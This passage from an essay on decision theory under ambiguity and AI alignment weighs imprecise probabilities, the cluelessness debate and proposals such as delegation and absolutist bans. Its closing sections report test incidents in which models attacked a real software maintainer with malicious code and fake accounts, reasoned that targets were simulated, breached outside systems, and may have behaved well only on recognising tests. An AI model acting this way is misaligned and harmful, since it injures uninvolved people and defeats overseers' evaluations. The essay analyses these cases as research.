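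The philosopher Roger White used a puzzle of this kind against imprecise probabilities in 2010. James Joyce defended them by replying that the message ties the coin to something you know nothing about, so your opinion of the coin should become just as vague. This is a reasonable account of the evidence, but the agent still pays to avoid accurate information, so it will be hard to improve its choices by giving it more.

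The opposite problem, inertia, occurs when a range never narrows. Suppose an agent's credal set contains many priors for a coin, each of which starts with a guess m for the chance of heads and treats it as if it came from w earlier tosses. After h heads in n tosses, the estimate is

(w × m + h) / (w + n).

After 90 heads in 100 tosses, priors with w = 2 and any m from 0 to 1 give estimates between 88% and 90%. If w is 1,000, the range is still 8% to 99%. If the set has no upper limit on w, the range remains 0 to 1 however many tosses the agent sees. An AI system that used such a set for its river model would never build the large irrigation scheme, even after centuries of good records. Designers can prevent this by setting an upper limit on w, but they then have to decide how high it should be.

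### A contest between precise and imprecise agents

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, describe simulations that show how much imprecision can reduce winnings even without complete inertia. Their computer players bet on a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on the next or abstain and get nothing. The computer picked a random price δ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, and a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ.

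If the chance of heads is p, betting on heads earns p − δ on average and betting on tails earns δ − p. A player that knew p would bet on heads when the price δ was below p and on tails when it was above p.

The standard Bayesian player started with a flat prior, which treats every bias of the coin as equally likely, and maximised its expected winnings. Its opponents were imprecise Bayesians, which started with a set of priors ranging from favouring heads to favouring tails. Imprecise Bayesians have no standard decision rule, so the researchers tried nine. Each test had 1,000 games, and the coin's chance of heads was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. All players saw the same tosses and prices.

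Stan earned significantly more on average. It consistently beat all its opponents when the coin was strongly biased. With other biases, some opponents matched it, but none did better. Stan was also better at avoiding a net loss, which is more surprising because people often use cautious rules to avoid losses.

In an invented example, the first four tosses are all heads and the price is 0.6. Stan uses Laplace's rule to put the chance of heads at 5/6, and bets on heads. An imprecise player starts with priors that put the chance of heads at 10% to 90%, each counting as much as ten earlier tosses, so its estimates now range from 36% to 93%. If it bets only when all its priors agree, it abstains. If the true chance of heads is 90%, it misses an average gain of 0.3. Radzvilas and colleagues found that such missed gains mattered later, because players that abstained had fewer early winnings to cover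 their losses.

The imprecise players could have used narrower sets of priors and lost less, but those sets would have represented their ignorance less faithfully. Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma. They do not think it justifies abandoning imprecise probabilities altogether, and note that the two approaches usually lead to the same behaviour in the long run.

These results are good evidence that wide credal sets waste information in simple, repeated problems. They provide much less evidence about misspecification. The coin's bias never changed and Stan's prior included it, so the problem was realizable. No bet could lose more than 1 unit, so no agent faced a disaster. In the earlier experiment with a hidden trap, the Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior did far worse than the cautious agent.

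### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

A credal set requires a list of possible outcomes, which an agent may be unable to write. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this leaves impartial agents with no reason to prefer any option. An agent is impartial in this sense if it gives weight to everyone its actions affect, however distant in time or space.

Such an agent can only think of coarse outcomes, such as "a misaligned AI takes over", because it cannot picture whole futures in detail. Each coarse outcome covers a vast number of worlds, and the agent puts everything it has not thought of into a catch-all. To give a coarse outcome a single value, the agent would have to weight the worlds inside it, and DiGiovanni thinks any exact weights would be arbitrary. He therefore considers every reasonable way of filling in the details, which gives each option an interval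 of expected values.

One of his examples is research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Suppose the research makes a permanent takeover by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. It makes lasting control by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, control by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and all other futures 0.9 points more likely. If these outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the research has an expected value of

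−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

If control by benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni considers both values reasonable, so the agent cannot tell whether the research does more good than harm. The probabilities are just as uncertain, since the research might speed up AI development or make companies complacent.

DiGiovanni compares options using the maximality rule. Like Bewley's rule, it ranks one option above another only if the first has higher expected value under every distribution in the set, so it often leaves two options unranked.

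Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar of pay should decide between them. If the jobs are incomparable, the dollar makes one slightly better, but each is still the better job under some of your probability distributions. A small piece of new evidence therefore won't usually help an agent in DiGiovanni's position choose.

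Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, quotes a later summary that divides the argument into three premises:

1. The normative premise is that an impartial preference for A over B needs grounds to "expect" that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such grounds, and should not force a best guess.
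3. The empirical premise is that our understanding really is that coarse for every pair of actions.

DiGiovanni concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. He supports the empirical premise with cases where a new consideration made a seemingly good action seem bad. For example, early warnings about advanced AI may have helped inspire the companies that now build it. He also argues that the possibilities people happen to think of are a biased sample of those that exist.

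He does not apply this conclusion to everyday choices. When you eat a sandwich, you understand what is likely to happen, and sandwiches have a long record of being safe. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide an agent that cannot compare total consequences. A system that cares only about one valley's water and harvests may therefore avoid the problem, while one that tries to improve the whole future would face it in every decision.

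### Acting on a best guess

The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition for replies in August 2026. The forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists more than two dozen essays, including replies by Michael Dickens, Ben West and a contributor who signs as jc.

Dickens rejects the conceptual premise and argues that impartial agents should act as if they had precise probabilities, even if they never write them down. He points out that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a sandwich either. Geopolitical forecasters give useful probabilities without listing every possibility. He sees no point on the scale from predicting dice rolls to predicting the far future at which forecasting suddenly becomes impossible.

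Dickens also thinks unknown effects can cancel out on average. Suppose Alice has two hidden piles of weights. She is right-handed, which might make the right pile heavier, but English speakers read from left to right, which might make the left pile heavier. Dickens would not expect the piles to weigh exactly the same, but he would consider each equally likely to be the heavier one. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which way the unknown effects point is no reason to assume that they are exactly symmetrical. If we discover a new danger, for example, that should also change our view of the dangers we have not yet discovered.

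Dickens is right that there is no sharp boundary, but DiGiovanni doesn't need one. He says two options become incomparable once their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about the details, and that dependence is a matter of degree. The success of forecasters supports using best guesses where people can check the results, but nobody has such a record for effects on the far future. Dickens therefore gives agents a workable policy but does not show that the action they choose is better than the alternatives.

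*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that a question being hard does not justify claiming that nobody could form a reasonable judgment about it, however carefully they investigate. This is a good reason not to end the inquiry early, but it is a weaker objection to DiGiovanni's claim about what we can justify now, since he accepts that much more evidence might make some actions comparable.

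### Estimating unawareness from past surprises

West treats unawareness as a lack of computation. People often know all the relevant facts but have not yet combined them, so he proposes to estimate how much further thought would change their minds. Let v be the current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let R be the expected total of the squared changes that further thought would make to it. If the agent cannot predict the direction of those changes, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

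P(further thought reverses the ranking) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

If R is 1, the chance of a reversal is at most 10% when v is 3 and at most about 1% when v is 10. West suggests estimating R from the size of earlier changes, which assumes that people tend to think of the most important considerations first.

The chess engine Stockfish similarly searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In West's example, the preferred move changes at the 16th round of search and changes back at the 18th. That move is still preferred at the 20th, so the engine stops searching and plays it.

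This reply targets the empirical premise, and it works when the agent already has the facts it needs. It could have helped a conservationist who knew that her moth ate many kinds of plant and had not thought about what that implied, but not one who had never learned this. Chess is also unusually favourable, because the rules are complete and engineers can tune the stopping rule on the results of many games. West acknowledges that his method cannot assess whether the agent's information is good, and that the estimated chance of a reversal may be large. For the far future, R is itself a guess about considerations that nobody has found yet.

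### Leaving the choice to better-informed successors

jc challenges the normative premise by arguing that evidence about an expert's conclusion can justify a preference even if we cannot follow the expert's reasoning. A patient can reasonably prefer one treatment to another because a well-informed doctor recommends it.

This leads to an argument for keeping options open. Suppose one policy commits to A now, while another gathers information and lets a better-informed successor choose between A and B. Whatever the successor learns, it can still choose A, so it will never consider its own choice worse than A. We can therefore prefer the second policy without knowing what the successor will discover. jc adds that gathering information must not remove any options or have large effects of its own.

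When those conditions hold, this is a good counterexample to the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified. They hold fairly well if the valley system surveys the river for a season before it builds anything, but they are much harder to meet when the goal covers the whole future. In his comments on another entry, DiGiovanni argues that any real attempt to build knowledge or resources probably has large side effects, which the agent also cannot weigh.

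dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tests the related claim that agents do better by acting on best guesses than by treating options as incomparable. One model in this essay favours exploring unfamiliar options first and using the best of them later. A critic replied that this pays only if enough time remains to benefit from the discoveries, and that an agent may have no idea how much time it has.

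The argument also depends on how the successor uses its information. A maxmin agent that updates each distribution separately can end up with a worse guarantee after learning something true, as happens with the urn and the matching coin, so it might prefer to commit now. Keeping options open therefore works best when the successor has a single prior or sticks to a plan made in advance.

### Getting more guidance from the same set

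Thornley argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because agents can choose at random. Suppose an agent knows so little about some claim X that the probability of X could be below 1% or above 99%. The agent has three options. The first saves 100 people if X is true, the second saves 100 people if X is false, and the third saves one person for certain. Maximality does not rank either of the risky options above the safe one. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the risky options, it saves 50 people on average whatever the probability of X, which is better than saving one.

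If an option is not the best under any distribution in the set, then under standard mathematical conditions some random mixture of options beats it. Thornley recommends avoiding such options and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. An agent could do this by picking one distribution from its set and maximising expected value under it, much as Dickens recommends.

The argument refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it gives limited guidance. Thornley proposed to identify bad options by comparing them with very similar ones, such as a $5 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. He conceded that this test does not work after a reader found a flaw in it. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, added that an option can be uniquely best under one distribution and terrible under another. Clifton also noted that the preference for a coin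 toss disappears once the coin has landed, because maximality ranks neither risky option above the safe one. This reversal resembles the one in the urn case, and the discussion under the essay considers the same repair, making the set rectangular.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to the maximality rule itself. Suppose an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, lies between −0.001 and 1,000,000. Maximality gives no verdict. If a tiny piece of evidence raises the lower limit to 0.001, the action suddenly becomes strictly better. Vinding thinks preferences should come in degrees, and suggests this measure for intervals that include zero:

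D = (highest value + lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

An interval from −1 to 100 gives a D of 0.98, which is close to a full preference for acting. To compare two actions, he divides the distance between the midpoints of their intervals by the sum of their half-widths.

Vinding makes a good case against the sudden jump, but using the midpoint brings back much of the precision that DiGiovanni wanted to avoid. In the valley example, with confidence between 95% and 99%, the midpoints are 67 for Plan A and 59.4 for Plan B. These equal the plans' expected utilities at 97% confidence, so the system leans towards Plan A, which may flood the valley. Clifton also pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. Vinding replied that the background may matter when we compare expectations about total outcomes, and he presents the midpoint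 only as a simple example of a graded rule.

Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays and that the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is weak evidence for the argument because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

### Findings that would favour one side

The betting simulations would test misspecification better if the coin's bias changed partway through, or if a few bets carried a hidden risk of ruin. If the imprecise players then beat a range of sensible priors, that would support using credal sets when a model may be wrong. Designers would have a good reason to prefer a single prior with a large penalty for disasters if Stan still did better.

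Researchers could also test West's proposal on past decisions whose outcomes are known. If people rarely reversed their views once those views were changing only slightly, agents could use past surprises to decide when to stop thinking. If major reversals were just as common after long periods of little change, DiGiovanni's pessimism would look more justified. West suggests varying the stopping rule of a chess engine, because his analogy would be weaker if only a finely tuned rule played well.

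DiGiovanni proposes comparing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often new considerations have overturned accepted views. If a method stayed accurate even in fields where this happened often, that would support acting on best guesses in unfamiliar conditions. If every method lost its accuracy in those fields, an agent would have more reason to suspend judgment about distant effects and rely on goals whose results people can check.

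## Whether an aligned AI needs better decision theory first

Every rule for acting on uncertain beliefs and values has known failures. Designers could wait for a better theory, or they could build an AI that serves people's values and leave the remaining problems to existing methods or to the AI itself. "Decision theory" here includes both the choice of a rule and the more basic question of how an agent should work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not take.

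### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting comes mainly from Soares and Fallenstein, in their 2014 agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from Kosoy, who wants mathematical proofs of how well an agent will learn and act. It has five premises:

1. A powerful agent will meet situations unlike any that its designers tested.
2. Some of the mistakes it could make there would be irreversible.
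3. Designers therefore need to know why the agent will choose well, because a good test record is not enough.
4. No existing rule explains this for an agent that may have a wrong model and wrong values and must also reason about itself.
5. People cannot safely leave the missing theory to the AI.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem of unfamiliar situations with an experiment from 2002. A search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the circuit board would never have revealed this solution.

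The danger of irreversible mistakes is also hard to dispute. The valley's water system cannot undo a flood. Kosoy and her co-authors proved their learning guarantees under the assumption that an agent can recover from early errors.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain why designers need theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move in a game necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea lets programmers judge whether a shortcut makes sense. Soares and Fallenstein admit that in many fields working machines came before the theory, and argue only that this order is too dangerous when mistakes can cost lives. But a theorem protects people only where its assumptions hold, and they may not hold in an unfamiliar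 situation.

An example with two valleys shows why reasoning about oneself is difficult. Suppose they share a river, and each has an identical copy of the water system. If both copies save water, each valley gains 3 units. If both take extra, each gains 1. If only one takes extra, its valley gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so each copy treats the other's choice as fixed. Taking extra then always looks 1 unit better, so both copies do it and each valley gains 1. But two copies with the same software and data will make the same choice, so saving would have given each valley 3.

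Soares and Fallenstein ask what an agent should assume if the other system runs the same method in a different programming language, or acts the same way only 98% of the time. If the 98% holds whatever the agent does, saving is worth 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 and taking extra is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06. But one of these figures is for a choice the agent will not make, and there is no accepted theory of when the 98% would still apply. Infra-Bayesian agents can handle some problems that involve predictors, but their method of updating makes it harder to correct their values later.

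The problem becomes harder when an agent designs a more capable successor. The agent cannot work out everything the successor would do, because if it could, it would already be just as capable. An agent that relies on formal proof also cannot fully verify that a successor that reasons the same way is sound, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed.

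Soares and Fallenstein think that whether people can leave the theory to an AI depends on the task. An AI with poor vision would have good reasons to improve its vision, so people could let it do that research. An AI with a reason to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design agents that accept correction. They also think it would be hard to ask an AI for good ways to revise its confidence in a claim if nobody yet understood probability theory. But they say early AI systems could do part of the work if people had enough reason to trust the results.

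### Leaving decision theory to the AI

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that people may be able to delegate the whole question. Let U(w) be how good a person would judge a world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. To maximise the expected value of U, an AI needs probabilities for different worlds and an account of what would follow from each action, and people disagree about how to supply both. Christiano therefore suggests scoring actions directly:

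U′(a) = how good the person would judge action a to be after idealised reflection.

The AI picks the action with the highest expected U′. The person's reflection would settle which decision theory is correct, and until the AI knows the answer, it treats the question like its other uncertainties.

One objection is that the reflecting person would have to understand the consequences of every action. Christiano replies that reflection only needs to make the person as wise as the AI, because the AI could not base its choice on consequences it cannot foresee.

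In the two valleys, suppose the AI thinks people might decide either to treat the other copy's choice as fixed or to expect it to match. Taking extra water is 1 unit better on the first view, and saving water is 2 units better on the second. If the AI averages over the two views, it will save water when it thinks people are more than one-third likely to settle on the second.

But averaging is itself a decision rule. An AI that applied the maxmin rule to both views would take extra water, because this yields at least 1 unit on either view, while saving might yield nothing. With Christiano's method, people don't have to commit to a final theory, but the AI still needs a rule in the meantime, and that rule can determine what it does.

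Christiano sees a different weakness, which is that a real AI may not score every action, since it also has to decide what to think about. If its internal design depends on maximising the value of worlds, replacing U with U′ may not work. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but finds the case weaker than people often assume.

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument from unawareness appeared earlier, has written a short dialogue about the limits of delegation. In it, two copies of an AI that is extremely capable wherever objective feedback exists wonder whether to cooperate with distant superintelligences they can never contact, on the grounds that similar minds may make similar choices. The second copy proposes to follow the most reasonable decision theory and probabilities. Asked what that means, it suggests letting more copies reflect on the question, which the two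 are already doing. Later the first copy defends its principles of reasoning by pointing to their past success, and the second replies that those principles define what counts as success. Finally the second copy suggests idealising the recorded views of their human developers, but cannot say what "idealise" means.

DiGiovanni calls the story a caricature, but it exposes a gap in Christiano's definition, which relies on the same word. AI systems proved several famous theorems in 2026, and software checked some of the proofs line by line. Such software could also confirm Savage's theorem about expected utility and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem about the maxmin rule, but that would not show which set of axioms a good agent should satisfy.

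DiGiovanni concludes that the first AIs that people hand such questions to must start with attitudes that people would endorse. In his example, an AI commits to whatever its wisest earlier self would have wanted, and it defines wisdom in terms of its original priors. The commitment still binds the AI if it later stops believing in Bayesian reasoning.

This shows that people cannot delegate everything, but it doesn't follow that they must solve decision theory first. Human philosophers have no neutral starting point either, so a theory that people finished in advance would rest on the same kind of judgment. The dialogue better supports the smaller task of giving early AIs sensible starting attitudes and keeping them from making permanent commitments while they reflect. That works for trade with distant minds, which can wait, but it helps less with urgent decisions, such as how to respond to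 a storm that will reach the valley tonight.

Wei Dai, who proposed an influential theory in which agents choose whole policies in advance, also doubts that people will settle decision theory in time. He would rather learn how to do philosophy well enough that an AI could find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. A critic asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove flaws that people cannot detect. Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, so checking could never rule them all out. He suspects that a roughly correct way of doing philosophy would correct itself more reliably than a roughly correct decision theory would. He acknowledges that this is a guess, but it makes the argument for delegation depend on how well AIs reason about questions that no test can settle.

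### Values that steer the search for plans

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that an agent's values must be accurate enough to survive unlimited optimisation. He describes values as influences on decisions. For example, someone who values candy may plan to buy some when hungry or reach for it when they see it. They would still value candy if they lost a few of these habits, and there is no candy score in their head to maximise.

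Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about her ratings of his work, he has a reason to look for anything that earns a high rating, including ways to fool her. She would then have to rate every plan he could think of correctly. If she makes him care about the work itself, he has no reason to look for her mistakes. Turner argues that an AI that values diamonds and can predict the effects of its own thinking would similarly avoid lines of thought likely to trick it, because being tricked would leave it with fewer diamonds.

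This is a good reply to the claim that optimisation must turn every small value error into a disaster. An agent that considers only a few plans suggested by its values is also less affected by the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, the best-looking of three equally good options seemed 0.85 units better than it was. With a million options, it would seem about 4.9 units better.

However, a more capable agent can consider more plans, so this protection may weaken just as the stakes rise. The agent can also avoid only the mistakes it can predict. If the valley system gives the marsh no value, its search will not steer it towards saving the marsh. Turner agrees that a superintelligence that mainly valued the wrong things would be fatal. His reply also leaves the two-valley problem unsolved, because an agent with good values still has to decide what to assume about its copy.

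### Firm limits on what an agent may do

Barrington (2023) proposes in *Absolutist AI* to forbid certain acts however much good they might do. Suppose designers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would want a large number of people killed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that their AI has a fault that makes it recommend this. If the AI recommends it, the odds are about a thousand to one that the AI is faulty. A ban will therefore almost always improve the outcome, even if nobody knows the correct theory of choice.

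The difficulty is risk. A ban on acts that are certain to kill would allow very dangerous ones, while a ban on any chance of killing would rule out driving to the shops. Barrington's agent works in three steps:

1. It calculates each action's expected "deontic weight", which measures how seriously the action might violate a duty.
2. It rounds this weight to the nearest multiple of some number n.
3. It picks the action with the best rounded weight and breaks ties by ordinary expected value.

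Suppose killing one person has a weight of −1 and n is 0.1. Plan A has a 1% chance of a flood that kills 50 people, so its expected weight is −0.5. Plan B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one worker, so its expected weight is −0.001, which rounds to zero. The system rejects Plan A however much water it would deliver. Barrington rounds the expected weight instead of ignoring small probabilities because an agent that ignored a 1-in-1,000 chance would treat that chance of one death the same as that chance of a billion deaths.

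Many small risks could still add up. Ten actions with a weight of −0.04 each would all round to zero, although their total is −0.4. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent accumulates risk.

An agent of this kind violates Savage's sure-thing principle. In Barrington's example, a man has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't pull it. If an empty chamber comes up, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. A 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger. But if he knew which chamber would come up, he should refuse in either case. With 1,000 other lives at stake, looking at the chamber first would raise expected deaths from 0.01 to 10.

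Barrington replies that this agent is not irrational by its own standards, because it does not judge actions only by their outcomes. This defence is fair, but the people whose lives depend on the agent might prefer that it never looked.

Barrington also explains why a duty is better than a useful false belief. A capable AI will draw further conclusions from a false belief, and these may lead to new mistakes. The same objection applies to the proposal in *Epistemic Traps* to build agents that overestimate risk. A duty leaves the agent's model accurate. It could also make an AI accept shutdown even without the uncertainty that the off-switch game requires. The AI might prefer to keep running, but it would have duties not to interfere with the shutdown button and to obey it.

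These limits protect people better from wrong values than from a wrong model. If the system estimates the chance of the flood at 0.05% instead of 1%, Plan A's weight becomes −0.025, which rounds to zero, and the ban no longer applies. A similar problem could arise during training. Barrington suggests that one module could propose the most valuable plans while another vetoes those with unacceptable risks, and argues that the first would learn not to propose plans that the second rejects. But the first module might also learn which dangerous plans the second wrongly accepts. Even so, designers can write and test a few duties without a complete decision theory, so this is the most practical of the three replies.

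### What deployed models do with better information

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity exercises. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

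During the attack, the model wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. This looks like a simple model error, and if it caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. To the model's running summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

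After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

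These results count against lack of information as the main cause, because better information changed the model's answers but not its conduct. They do not rule out model error. A model's answer to a direct question may differ from the assumption it relies on during a long task, and Mythos 5 often still described the maintainer as simulated while it attacked. Everything in the replays was simulated, so a model that suspected this was correct.

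The model's reasons suggest a different kind of error. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of being an AI. Human programmers use these tools too, so the signs should not have changed the odds. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training caused it by rewarding the model for completing tasks, but they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

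If they are right, a better decision rule would not have prevented the attack. Expected utility already gives the correct answer: if completing the exercise is worth 1 unit and attacking a real person does 1,000 units of harm, an agent should attack only if it puts the chance that the person is real below about 0.1%. But every rule in decision theory takes beliefs as an input, and here the system's goal seems to have distorted its beliefs. The incident supports Soares and Fallenstein's claim that designers need to understand why a system behaves well, but gives little support to the claim that decision theory is the understanding they lack.

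The incident is also a problem for Turner's expectation that a reflective agent will avoid fooling itself. An agent that mainly values finishing its task loses nothing, by its own standards, when it talks itself out of a concern about harm. The results give Barrington mixed support. An explicit ban reduced attacks far more than the 16 facts had, but it still failed in 12% of runs, which an absolute limit should not do. However, the ban was only a line of text, and Barrington wants to train such limits into the agent.

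Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which wrong information played a larger part. Claude models were told during tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning there. Even a model that starts with false information can do less harm if it takes contrary evidence seriously.

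Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never tried to. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that these models behaved well because they recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results of its commands as fabricated.

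### How language models choose under ambiguity

In a simpler test, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had language models choose between a bet on a known 50% chance and a bet on an urn with unknown contents. Most of the small open models it tested almost always took the known chance, far more often than people typically do. Steering some of them towards sadness with one technique weakened this preference, and a preference that shifts with an induced mood is a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Always choosing the known chance also does not prove that a model follows the maxmin rule, because a Bayesian who thinks the urn equally likely to favour either side is indifferent between the bets if they pay the same, and so could make the same choices.

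Other work is more favourable. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five leading models on uncertainty, risk and adapting to changed rules, and found their decisions near-optimal. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) puts an Ellsberg question to language models and asks for a choice, a confidence level and an explanation. Answers like these may be weak evidence of how models handle long tasks, since Mythos 5 also answered well when researchers asked it directly.

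### Results that would change minds

Researchers could train several AIs to start from different decision rules and let each reflect on which rule is best. If they all reached a view that careful people also accepted, Christiano's case for delegation would be much stronger. If each AI ended up defending the rule it started with, DiGiovanni's worry would look justified. The AIs would also need different training data, because agreement among systems that had read the same philosophy would prove little.

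The strongest evidence for Soares and Fallenstein's argument would be an agent that had accurate information and good values, followed its decision rule faithfully, and still did serious harm because it misjudged how its copies or predictors would respond. Researchers could look for this by letting copies of one model manage a shared resource like the river. If models with ordinary training cooperated reliably, even with near-copies, a theory of such cases would seem less urgent.

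Researchers could test Turner's reply by giving an agent more time to plan and measuring how far its chosen plans fall short of its own estimates. A shortfall that grew quickly would suggest that its values had become a target for its search. Researchers could test Barrington's two-module design in a similar way, by improving only the module that proposes plans. If more harmful plans then passed the veto, the limits would not be firm enough for a powerful agent.

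Researchers could better separate the possible causes of the attacks in the AISI replays by changing the facts, the reward for finishing and the explicit rules one at a time, using models that cannot tell they are being tested. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) develops a way to study how closely choices follow expected utility and applies it to language models, which could help measure the effect of each change. If accurate facts stopped the attacks once the reward for finishing was lower, that would point to training as the cause. If the attacks continued, designers would have to look for a cause that better information and incentives cannot remove.
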